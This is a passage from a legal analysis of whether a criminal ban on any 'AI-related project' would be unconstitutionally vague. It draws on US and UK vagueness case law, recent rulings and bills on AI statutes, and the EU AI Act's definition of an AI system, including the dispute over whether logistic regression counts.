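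Requiring proof of intent or knowledge can also reduce a law's vagueness. A shop that deliberately markets a pipe for smoking cannabis has little basis for claiming it had no notice that the law applied. The strongest example is *Screws v. United States* (1945). A Georgia sheriff and two other men had beaten Robert Hall, a Black prisoner, to death, and the federal government prosecuted them for wilfully depriving him of his constitutional rights. They objected that those rights were scattered across court decisions and still changing, so no official could know what the offence covered. The leading opinion upheld the statute by reading "wilfully" to require a purpose to deprive someone of a right that the Constitution or the courts had already made definite. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Court relied on a knowledge requirement to answer a similar objection to a law on substances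 resembling banned drugs.

How much a mental element protects a defendant depends on what the person has to know. If an offence covers only those who "knowingly" take part in an AI project, an electrician who wires a data centre without being told its purpose has a defence, but the researcher, who knows every fact about her tool, does not. She is unsure whether those facts amount to the offence, and courts do not usually accept ignorance of the law as an excuse. "Knowingly" would protect her only if the prosecution also had to prove that she knew her work was unlawful, or that she meant to cause a harm that the statute clearly defined.

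### Narrowing, severing and acquitting

Courts try to avoid striking down a vague law, and may instead give it a narrower meaning, as the US Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010). Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, was charged with conspiring to deprive shareholders of his "honest services". The phrase could cover almost any disloyalty at work, so the Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks, which had been central to earlier cases. Skilling had taken neither, so he had not committed the offence as the Court defined it. Three justices would have struck the law down because they thought the majority had in effect written a new one.

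A court can narrow a vague statute only if the statute's text or history supplies a clear core to which the court can limit it. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the government asked the Supreme Court to save a clause much like the one in *Dimaya* by applying it to the defendants' actual conduct. The Court refused because the text did not allow that reading. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "a vague law is no law at all," and Congress would have to rewrite the clause.

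A court can also sever the defective part of a law and leave the rest in force. In *Johnson*, the Court removed only the clause about risk. Burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives still counted as violent felonies because the statute named them. A drafter who puts specific examples and a general phrase in separate provisions may therefore keep the examples if a court strikes down the phrase. Severing can't save a law that contains only the general phrase.

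A court can also uphold the offence and acquit the defendant. British judges have reason to do this because they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can only interpret it compatibly with the European Convention as far as possible, or declare it incompatible and leave Parliament to act. In *R v Rimmington and Goldstein* (2005), the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the common-law offence of public nuisance. Harry Goldstein had posted a friend a cheque with salt in the envelope, as a joke about the age of the debt. The salt leaked at a sorting office soon after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and staff evacuated the building. The judges held that public nuisance, kept within its proper limits, was clear enough to satisfy Article 7 of the Convention. They quashed Goldstein's conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he knew, or should have known, that the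 salt would escape.

Goldstein's conviction was overturned because of his state of mind, but only after a trial and two appeals. When the Strasbourg court finds that a state has breached the Convention, the state must put matters right, because the court does not strike down laws itself. By then the applicant may have served the sentence.

### Rulings on AI statutes

By the end of 2026, only a few courts had dealt with vagueness in laws about AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind their systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources of the data, its size, and whether it includes personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, arguing among other things that the law was unconstitutionally vague. On 4 March, Judge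 Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against the company, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

xAI complained that the statute did not define "dataset" or "data point" and that the list of topics was open-ended. The judge's answers appear in the extracts that accompany The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A precise list followed the phrase "high-level summary", and a list need not be complete to be clear. xAI had itself used "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty, and it had not alleged that the industry found the term ambiguous. As in *Cantoni*, the judge expected a business to understand the vocabulary of its own trade.

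The judge left some questions open. xAI pointed out that the statute refers to data used in "training" in one place and in "development" in another, and the judge wanted more evidence about what the legislature meant and how the industry uses the words. He declined to decide whether the law covers systems that a developer has licensed from someone else, because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. xAI's motion called the law's provisions unconstitutional "on their face" under the Due Process Clause, but the judge treated the challenge as limited to the company's own situation.

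The decision is weak authority for a criminal ban. The judge held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and he said later evidence might lead to a different result. The law also requires companies to publish information and does not imprison anyone. xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

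*Kohls v. Bonta* was mainly about free speech. Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to make a parody of Kamala Harris, challenged two California laws on election deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Judge John Mendez struck down one of them, AB 2839, on 29 August 2025. He found that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025) and that it was not the least restrictive way to protect elections (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). He had already struck down its companion, AB 2655, because it conflicted with a federal law that shields online platforms from liability (Particle.news, *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban*). A drafter could not learn from these grounds how clearly an AI law must be written.

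In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found a Hawaii criminal law on AI-generated media void for vagueness. The law made it a crime, during election periods, to distribute "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people vote. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, but it became a felony if the person intended to cause violence or bodily harm. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and a Hawaii resident who posts political parody sued before anyone had charged them.

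The court ruled on 30 January 2026 that Hawaii's law violated free speech and was too vague. Speakers had to guess at the risk to decide whether a post was legal. Because the state did not have to prove actual harm, officials could judge the risk by their own values and pursue viewpoints they disliked. Hawaii argued that the recklessness requirement limited the law, but the court found that it made the central prohibition less clear.

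The mental element helped clarify the law in *Hoffman Estates* but not in Hawaii, because the shopkeeper knew how he was marketing his pipes, whereas a satirist had to predict how a joke would affect strangers' votes. Almost every political message is meant to change how people vote, so requiring recklessness about that effect did little to separate criminal posts from lawful ones. The ruling probably does not threaten all offences based on recklessness, because many ordinary laws punish people for recklessly endangering others, and the court stressed that it was applying the stricter scrutiny that political speech receives.

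The Hawaii court contrasted "artificial intelligence", which the statute defined, with "digital technology", which the statute left undefined and which could include even a trivial alteration to an image. The court did not find "artificial intelligence" vague. But the definition covered media made with either, so any limit on what counted as AI did not narrow the definition.

Colorado replaced its AI Act before a court ruled on whether it was too vague. The Act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, and xAI challenged it in federal court as "unconstitutionally vague" (Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*). On 27 April 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that the state would not enforce the Act for the time being (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*). The pause was not a ruling on the merits (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows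 Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, due to take effect in January 2027. It regulates "automated decision making technology" used for important decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

No court appears to have decided what "artificial intelligence" means in a statute that punishes or regulates it. The closest pending case may be at the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Sofia court hearing a dispute between two insurers referred ten questions, including whether software that an expert used to help produce a report is a "high-risk AI system" under the EU's AI Act. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and suggests that a literal reading would exclude the software, because the relevant category covers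 tools for judicial authorities and an expert is not one. The judges may never decide this question. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, believed that this case and another Bulgarian one were the first in any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive rules, and found structural problems in both.

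## Why does a ban on any AI-related project create legal uncertainty?

A lawyer in State C has no ruling on what "artificial intelligence" means in a criminal statute, and so has only the wording of the test clause to work from. Three terms in the clause are open to interpretation, and the lawyer has to decide what each one means before advising anyone.

### Three open terms

"Project" ordinarily means a planned piece of work with an aim, whatever its size. A school may well call twenty lines of code that a pupil writes for homework a project. It is also unclear when a project ends. If the hospital researcher finished her tool before the ban took effect and doctors still use it, a prosecutor could argue that the project continues, while the researcher could argue that it ended when the tool went into service.

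"Related to" can be read narrowly, to cover work that helps build or run AI, or broadly, to also cover work about AI, such as a newspaper investigation. Even on the narrow reading, it is unclear how close the link must be. A company that designs graphics chips may sell them to both gamers and data centres, and the clause doesn't specify what share of sales to data centres would make its chip design related to AI. The clause also makes no exception for safety testing, even when the testing is needed to enforce the ban. A government that suspected a company of breaking the ban would need engineers to examine the company's models, and that examination would itself be a project related to AI.

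American courts have had to limit similar wording. *Extremely Broad Laws* (Brennan-Marquez, 2019) mentions *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015) among recent cases on overreaching laws. The case concerned a statute that allowed deportation for drug convictions "relating to a controlled substance". The man had been convicted of possessing drug paraphernalia, a sock in which he had hidden four tablets. The Supreme Court blocked his deportation because the statute referred to a federal list of drugs and the government had not tied his conviction to any drug on it. The test clause has no such list that a court could use to limit "related to".

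"Artificial intelligence" is the hardest term to define. The hospital's old spreadsheet formula for predicting beds may be as simple as beds = a + b × admissions. The computer uses data from past days to calculate the values of a and b that minimize the sum of (actual beds − predicted beds)². This is linear regression, which statisticians did by hand long before computers existed. Training a frontier model follows the same principle, with a far more complicated formula and a vast number of adjustable values.

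Existing definitions differ on whether the bed formula counts as AI. In Weitzel's collection, the Council of Europe guidelines for journalists define AI to include any algorithmic system that uses statistical methods and assists human decisions, which covers the formula. Austria's strategy, also in the collection, describes computer systems that "exhibit intelligent behaviour", which probably leaves the formula out. Lawyers have similarly disputed whether regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

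The ordinary meaning of AI also changes over time. A spam filter can learn from messages that users have marked as junk, yet few office workers would call it AI today. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who helped coin the term, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". A court that relied on ordinary meaning might therefore exclude a program from the ban only because people had become used to it.

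| Activity | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model for sale | Yes | It meets every plausible reading of all three terms |
| Labelling X-ray reports for a model to learn from | Undecided | The work helps to build AI, but a labeller who does not know its purpose may not "take part" |
| Writing a homework script that fits a line to temperatures | Undecided | Both "project" and "artificial intelligence" are doubtful |
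| Running an office spam filter | Undecided | It may learn from data, but routine operation may not be a project |
| Designing a graphics chip | Undecided | The chip has other uses, and the clause sets no minimum link |
| Testing a suspect model for the government | Undecided | The words cover it, but a court might call that result absurd |
| Investigating an AI company for a newspaper | Undecided | The work is about AI but does not help to build it |
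| Repairing a bicycle by hand | No | It involves no computing |

### Schuett's six requirements

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law. The definition must not be over-inclusive, because EU measures must be proportionate, or under-inclusive, because a rule that misses its targets is ineffective. It must be precise and understandable to satisfy the principle of legal certainty in Europe and the vagueness doctrine in the US. As a matter of good legislative practice, it should also be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort using information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

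Existing definitions of AI failed the first three requirements. Schuett found it debatable whether they were understandable or practicable. The term "artificial intelligence" looks simple, but films encourage people to picture something human. A definition based on the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, would require courts to run experiments. The only requirement the definitions clearly met was flexibility, since some are decades old and still usable.

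The test clause, which does not define AI, is flexible and good at catching its targets. A self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians falls outside some definitions of AI, but building one is surely "related to" AI. However, the words "related to" also make the clause more over-inclusive.

Schuett called the problem inherent because a term as broad as "AI" will always cover systems with very different risks. He answered the objection that courts cope with many imprecise words by arguing that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is near the vague extreme, though he acknowledged that this grading was subjective. The argument is more persuasive against a law that relies on "AI" alone than against one that combines the term with other conditions. Schuett recommended combining conditions, and his sample scope clause, which does not use the term "AI", covers "facial recognition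 systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", meaning training on examples that come with the right answers.

### A definition for a purpose

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, assumes that no single definition of AI is correct. It treats each definition as a choice that suits some contexts and not others, and traces how drafters copy wording from one law into another with a different aim.

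The handbook discusses a 2018 US defence act that describes AI in five overlapping ways. One description includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. Congress wrote the definition for the Department of Defense, which needed a shared vocabulary for planning and budgeting. Breadth was useful there because new techniques would probably fit at least one of the five descriptions. But the definition could also include basic statistical models, and it does not specify how much human oversight is "significant". The handbook finds that such wording causes problems when lawmakers reuse it for regulation, which needs more precision. Under a criminal ban, wrongly counting a statistics program as AI could put someone in prison rather than just distort a budget.

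Garcia suggests in the closing chapter that legislators sometimes need not define AI, because they can prohibit discrimination, deception or unsafe products whatever tool a person uses. Garcia also observes that even in laws that define AI, other terms such as "developer" and "high-risk system" often determine who has to do what. The only such term in the test clause is "project". Leaving AI out of the law would not suit every treaty, however, because a treaty that aims to stop people from building a technology before it harms anyone has to describe that technology somehow.

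### Notice and arbitrary enforcement

Doubtful cases are common among people who write software or supply those who do. State C's government might say that the law is clear in the large majority of cases, as the Strasbourg court requires, because nearly everything people do, such as baking bread or repairing bicycles, plainly falls outside the clause. But this counts activities that no one would think of prosecuting.

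The government's better argument is that the clause is broad but clear, because it forbids everything with any connection to AI. Brennan-Marquez argues that American judges confuse breadth with uncertainty. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fishing captain had told his crew to throw undersized fish overboard, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. The Supreme Court limited "tangible object" to things used to record or preserve information. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the statute was "very broad" but "also very clear", since a fish is obviously an object.

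A very broad ban can still leave people unsure what is illegal, because they do not expect officials to enforce it literally. In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police disperse anyone loitering with a suspected gang member. Justice Stevens wrote that it was unclear which loitering the ordinance covered, since the city could not have meant to forbid a gang member and his father from standing outside a ballpark. A programmer in State C who added search suggestions to a shop's website would be similarly unsure whether the ban covered that work.

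Arbitrary enforcement is the more serious objection to the clause. *Vagueness Attacks on Searches and Seizures* describes how an open-ended offence effectively lets police observe what someone is doing, define the crime to cover it and then make an arrest. Brennan-Marquez compares very broad offences to general warrants, which gave agents of the British Crown almost unlimited power to search. He proposes letting courts hold a statute "void-for-breadth" even when it is clear. American courts do not yet recognise that ground, so a defendant would have to argue that the clause's breadth makes it vague or ask the court to read it narrowly.

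### Who stops and who carries on

Weitzel expects vague rules to deter cautious developers and attract risk-takers who hope to exploit the wording. The hospital would probably abandon its tool on its lawyer's advice, even if a court would eventually have allowed it. A richer and bolder company might rename its model "statistical software" and continue, in which case the ban would stop some of the least dangerous work first.

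There is weak evidence that legal uncertainty deters innovators and investors. Weitzel reports that some have begun to avoid the EU market, citing uncertainty about its AI law. Companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it, and Weitzel concedes that industry leaders might have criticised any version. He thinks the law's content is the more likely cause of their criticism, because the same leaders have asked for regulation elsewhere.

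If half the country's programmers have arguably broken the law, prosecutors have to choose whom to charge. They might sensibly choose the largest developers, but the clause would equally allow them to charge a critic of the government or a foreign student. The defendant could not easily show that the choice was improper, because the clause might cover her conduct too.

Borderline prosecutions could also weaken the ban. Judges who think prison is excessive for a homework script or a hospital tool are likely to read the clause narrowly. The Supreme Court did this for Yates, more than seven years after an officer first inspected his catch. Companies that train frontier models could then cite each acquittal in their own defence. If a court limited "project" to commercial work to spare a pupil, it might also exempt a well-funded non-profit laboratory.

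### Hawley's bill on work with China

Two American bills closely resembled the test clause. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced one of them, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, on 29 January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost AI model. The summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes the bill as a ban on "AI-related activities" with certain Chinese entities.

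The bill takes the definition of AI from the 2018 defence act and extends it to any other software or process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions". The bed formula is clearly AI under that wording. The bill would bar Americans from intentionally carrying out AI research or development in China, or with any Chinese university or company. It would also bar them from transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from China, so emailing a statistics paper to a colleague in Shanghai could be an offence. Senator Hawley's office said the research ban applied to American companies, but the text also covers universities and individuals.

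An individual who commits one of these research offences would face a fine of up to $1 million and lose federal grants and licences, but the offences carry no prison term. The bill also adds them to the list of "aggravated felonies" for which the government can deport non-citizens. Separate bans on trade and investment carry prison terms of up to twenty years, under penalties taken from export-control and sanctions statutes. The trade ban covers technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Intellectual property includes any copyrighted work, so the ban, read literally, would stop a bookseller from importing a statistics textbook written in Beijing.

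Two features make the bill easier to apply than the test clause. Its bans all require a link to China, which people can usually check, and its prison terms apply only to wilful violations, which generally means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, still thought the bill risked stifling American innovation. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview* still lists it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

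### Tennessee's bill on training chatbots

The other is the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), which Senator Becky Massey introduced in December 2025. The bill would have made it a Class A felony, punishable by fifteen to sixty years in prison, to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" to do any of eight things. The first two were to encourage or support suicide and criminal homicide. Others were much more ordinary, such as to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations", or to simulate a human being in appearance, voice or other mannerisms. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) warned that the bill would criminalise mainstream features of nearly every major chatbot.

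The bill's definitions did not remove the uncertainty. They excluded customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants from the term "artificial intelligence chatbot", but the offence applied to "artificial intelligence", a wider term that included chatbots and other machine-based systems. A company that trained a customer-service bot to speak in a natural human voice therefore could not be sure that the exclusion protected it.

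The mental element of the offence was also uncertain. A developer may train a model to be kind, knowing that some lonely users will find it comforting but not aiming to comfort them. The bill's words, "train artificial intelligence to", suggest that the developer must intend the result or at least train for it. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), from the state's advisory commission on intergovernmental relations, paraphrased the offence as knowingly training an AI "in such a way as might cause" one of several harms, which is a much wider crime. If a state body and a careful reader can differ this much over a bill of a few pages, a developer could hardly be confident about what it prohibits.

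The felony never became law. Legislators turned the bill into a request for a study, which both chambers passed on 23 April 2026. According to FastDemocracy, a service that tracks legislation, the amended bill became law on 22 May and requires TACIR to report by 31 January 2027. The legislature also passed a separate law that year to stop chatbots from presenting themselves to the public as able to serve as qualified mental health professionals. That law resembles one of the eight items in Massey's list, probably the easiest to check, because a court can read what the chatbot told people. Legislators may have had reasons besides the wording for dropping the felony.

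### The case for broad wording

Buell (2008) makes a serious case for broad wording in *The Upside of Overbreadth*, arguing that lawmakers sometimes cannot reach conduct that deserves punishment without also reaching conduct that does not. An offence narrow enough to cover only the guilty will miss some of them. The problem is worst when offenders deliberately change what they do to avoid the law and have the money to do so. Large AI developers fit this description well, because they employ many lawyers and engineers and could redesign a training run to fall just outside a narrow definition.

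Broad wording also stays applicable longer as technology changes. Weitzel gives the example of a law on abusive images that defined AI by the method most image generators used in 2018. By 2024 most used a different method, and the law would have missed them. He would accept an over-inclusive definition where missing a dangerous system could do great harm, as with autonomous weapons, and prefers a narrower one where the stakes are low. A supporter of the test clause could argue that uncontrollable AI is dangerous enough to justify an over-inclusive definition too.

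To protect the innocent conduct that a broad law catches, Buell proposes relying more on the mental element and changing enforcement bodies and sentencing. This works best where the law targets a recognisable wrong. A broad fraud statute may cover many business dealings, but proof of an intent to cheat separates the swindler from the careless accountant. The test clause targets no such wrong, so proof of intent would not separate the hospital researcher from the head of a frontier laboratory.

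The argument about technical change is also weaker for crimes than for regulation. A regulator whose powers extend to a new technique can publish guidance, grant licences and give companies time to adjust, but when a crime extends to one, people who were working lawfully may become offenders without any legislature having considered their work. This favours broad wording for duties to register or report, and narrower wording for offences punishable by prison. Narrower offences would give evaders more room, but the state could use the reports to watch for evasion and amend the law when evaders found a gap.

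## How does the EU AI Act define what it regulates?

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system broadly, then attaches duties and fines, but no prison terms, to some of the systems the definition covers. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies directly in all 27 member states, so national parliaments do not write their own versions of the definition, whereas States A, B and C each wrote their own version of the test clause.

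### From a list of techniques to Article 3(1)

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft defined an AI system as software built with at least one technique from an annex and able to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by humans. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group that included statistical, search and optimisation methods. Critics objected that the draft covered almost all software, mainly because of this third group. Taking an average is a statistical method, and a program that plans routes for delivery vans uses optimisation.

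Critics also worried that the list would miss future techniques and that legislators could not update it fast enough, according to Poretschkin's *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026). In a compromise draft, the member states' governments removed the annex and moved machine learning and the logic-based approaches into recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before an EU law's articles and help courts interpret them. One recital named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as a form of machine learning. The final Act names no such method and uses a definition that closely follows the OECD's.

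The OECD defines an AI system in two sentences. The first describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The second adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness. EU legislators merged the two, so a remark about how AI systems differ became part of the test for whether something is an AI system. This is probably why some words in Article 3(1) don't exclude any systems.

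### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-based system" | Any computing hardware and software, including quantum computers | Nothing that runs on a computer |
| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human control, even if a person types in the input | Tools that people operate wholly by hand |
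| "May exhibit adaptiveness" | The system may keep learning in use but need not | Nothing |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer encodes or that an observer can deduce | Almost nothing |
| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Developers built it with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based techniques | Most conventional software |
| Outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories | Very little |
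| Influence on "physical or virtual environments" | Effects on objects, data or other software | Very little |

Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment." The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so deleting the phrase would not change the Act's scope. A spam filter that stops learning once installed is as much an AI system as one that learns from every message.

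The decisive word in the Act's definition is "infers". Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new input, but in the Act the word mainly concerns how people build the system. Recital 12 refers to a capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. A program is therefore usually conventional software if a programmer wrote all the steps that lead from input to output, but it may be an AI system if a computer derived some of them from examples. The hospital researcher's sorting tool easily meets this test, because training on old reports produced its sorting behaviour. The sundial that satisfied so many other definitions does not meet it, because it infers nothing.

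The boundary is less clear for logic- and knowledge-based techniques. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although they relied on knowledge that doctors supplied and learned nothing from data. Yet recital 12 excludes systems that merely carry out rules written solely by people. The difference may be whether a program combines its rules to reach new conclusions or simply executes them, but a programmer who writes diagnostic rules by hand could reasonably describe the same program either way.

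### Exclusions in the guidelines

The Commission presented the guidelines in February 2025 and issued the formal text, C(2025) 5053, on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and rules out any exhaustive list of what is or is not AI. This approach can work for a regulator, which can discuss a doubtful product with the company that makes it, but it would be much less satisfactory for someone who faced prison for guessing wrong.

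The guidelines describe four kinds of system that may fall outside the definition:

- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or using ordinary spreadsheet software
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's
- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a model that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating how clouds behave

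The Commission accepts that systems of the last two kinds may use machine learning. It excludes simple predictors because of their performance, and it treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This second reason nearly turns McCarthy's complaint that people stop calling a program AI once it works into a legal test. The chess example also fits poorly with another part of the guidelines, which lists search and optimisation methods among the techniques that make something AI.

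The law firm Matheson, in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system*, found it still unclear when a system goes beyond basic computation and counts as AI. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, developed a framework for applying the definition's seven elements.

The hospital's bed formula, beds = a + b × admissions, is hard to classify. If the hospital predicted only the average number of beds, the guidelines would exclude the calculation. But with this formula, the computer also finds the slope b from past data. The hospital runs it in a spreadsheet, but the exclusion for spreadsheets covers only software without AI functions, and textbooks commonly treat fitting a line to data as machine learning. Whether the formula is AI therefore depends on how the Act treats regression.

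### The dispute over logistic regression

Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as a number of beds. Logistic regression predicts a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. It first adds up weighted facts about the borrower to get a score:

s = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

It then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of repayment, 2 means about 88%, and −2 means about 12%. As with the bed formula, an analyst chooses the form of the equation and the computer finds the values of a, b₁, b₂ and so on, here from records of past loans.

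Banks often turn such a model into a scorecard. In an example from Poretschkin, an applicant gets 8 points for having no payments that were 30 to 59 days late, loses 13 for one, and loses 29 for two or more. Monthly income is worth from −4 points in the lowest band to 5 in the highest. One late payment therefore lowers the score by 21 points, more than twice the 9-point difference between the lowest and highest income bands.

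The Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the scorecard is an AI system, the bank will probably have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems; otherwise it has none of them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments about logistic regression delayed the guidelines.

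Paragraph 42 of the guidelines did not settle whether the Act covers regression. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Banks understood this to mean that regression itself is outside the Act. But the sentence can also mean that regression is one of the established methods, and that the exclusion covers only systems that make such methods run faster. Under that reading, the exclusion would not cover a bank's scorecard, because a scorecard is produced by regression and does not speed it up.

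The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights organisation, argued for the narrower exclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It pointed to paragraph 45, which distinguishes adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently from adjustments to its decision-making model. An authority that uses logistic regression to decide who is eligible for public assistance is adjusting a decision-making model, so in the Council's view the Act applies.

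The Council also found that paragraph 42 contradicts recital 12. Under the recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but the paragraph describes models that can infer without going beyond it. Poretschkin noticed the same contradiction and also objected that the word "optimisation" does not separate regression from the rest of machine learning, because fitting any machine-learning model means minimising its errors, which is mathematical optimisation. The Commission kept the sentence in its formal text of July 2025, more than five months after the Council had criticised it.

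Paragraph 45 is not conclusive, because it refers to adjusting the decision-making model "in an intelligent way". A bank could reply that a computer does nothing intelligent when it calculates a few weights for a formula an analyst has already chosen. But the Council's reading fits the Act's purpose better. Legislators listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, and banks often do it with logistic regression, so excluding the method would remove many of the systems that the listing seems to target. Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025) made the same point from the industry's side. It expected the exclusion to be welcome and potentially "hugely impactful", but warned that authorities and courts might not follow it.

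Poretschkin ranks systems by how much the data, rather than a human designer, determine how they get from input to output. The ranking covers only systems that learn from data, so it does not resolve whether the Act covers expert systems.

| What the data determine | Example | If paragraph 42 excludes regression | If fitting numbers is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hand-written lending rules | Not AI | Not AI |
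| Numbers in a fixed formula | Linear or logistic regression | Not AI | AI |
| Which of several prepared formulas to use | Software that selects which facts about a borrower count | Unclear | AI |
| The structure of the rules | A decision tree built from past loans | AI | AI |
| The features that the system looks for | A neural network | AI | AI |

Poretschkin also argues that an assessor has to look at the whole process that produced a scorecard. A bank might let software choose the income bands from the data, or have an analyst choose them by hand. The two scorecards could look identical to a customer, yet the first involves more inference. A bank could therefore bring its scorecard closer to the exclusion by having people do more of the work, without making its decisions any fairer.

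In April 2026, lenders and insurers feared that the Commission's AI Office was reconsidering its position. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written on behalf of about 2,500 financial companies, asked the Commission to confirm that stand-alone regression is not AI. It argued that people specify the structure of these models, can trace every result and do not let the models adapt by themselves. It conceded that regression may be part of an AI system when other components keep retraining the model or generating new features.

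The banks have a fair complaint about planning, since they had based investments on the 2025 guidelines. Their legal argument is weaker because it relies heavily on the models being transparent and unable to adapt. Article 3(1) does not require an AI system to be opaque, and it makes adaptiveness optional. The committee also listed rule-based expert systems in health insurance as an example of software that is not AI, although the Commission counts some expert systems as AI.

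### Duties that depend on use

The Act attaches most duties to particular uses, so the regression dispute matters a great deal to banks but hardly at all to the hospital's bed planners. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. For instance, its guidelines describe a trained spam filter as an AI system, but an office that runs one has almost no duties under the Act, whereas its staff would risk prison under the test clause.

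Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. A system with a listed use may fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, but its provider must document that assessment and register the system. Article 50 adds transparency duties for systems such as chatbots and those that generate deepfakes.

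Article 4 places one light duty on providers of any AI system and on deployers (those who use one professionally). It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support it. If a hospital's bed formula counted as an AI system, the hospital might have to offer its planners some training.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but it does not exempt trials in real-world conditions. The researcher could therefore build her tool without breaking the Act. Once doctors relied on it, the hospital would probably be the provider of an AI system, and the system would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The hospital would then have to do paperwork and testing, but it could keep the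 tool.

This design makes a broad definition tolerable because a company usually has a serious duty only if its product is AI and has a listed use. Doubt about whether a product is AI therefore matters only when the product has a listed use. The test clause has no second condition of this kind. A ban on building dangerous AI could not simply copy the Act's solution, because the Act mostly applies when a product goes on sale or into use, and the ban would have to apply earlier.

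### General-purpose AI models

The Act has a second definition, in Article 3(63), for general-purpose AI models, because a list of uses works badly for models this versatile. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

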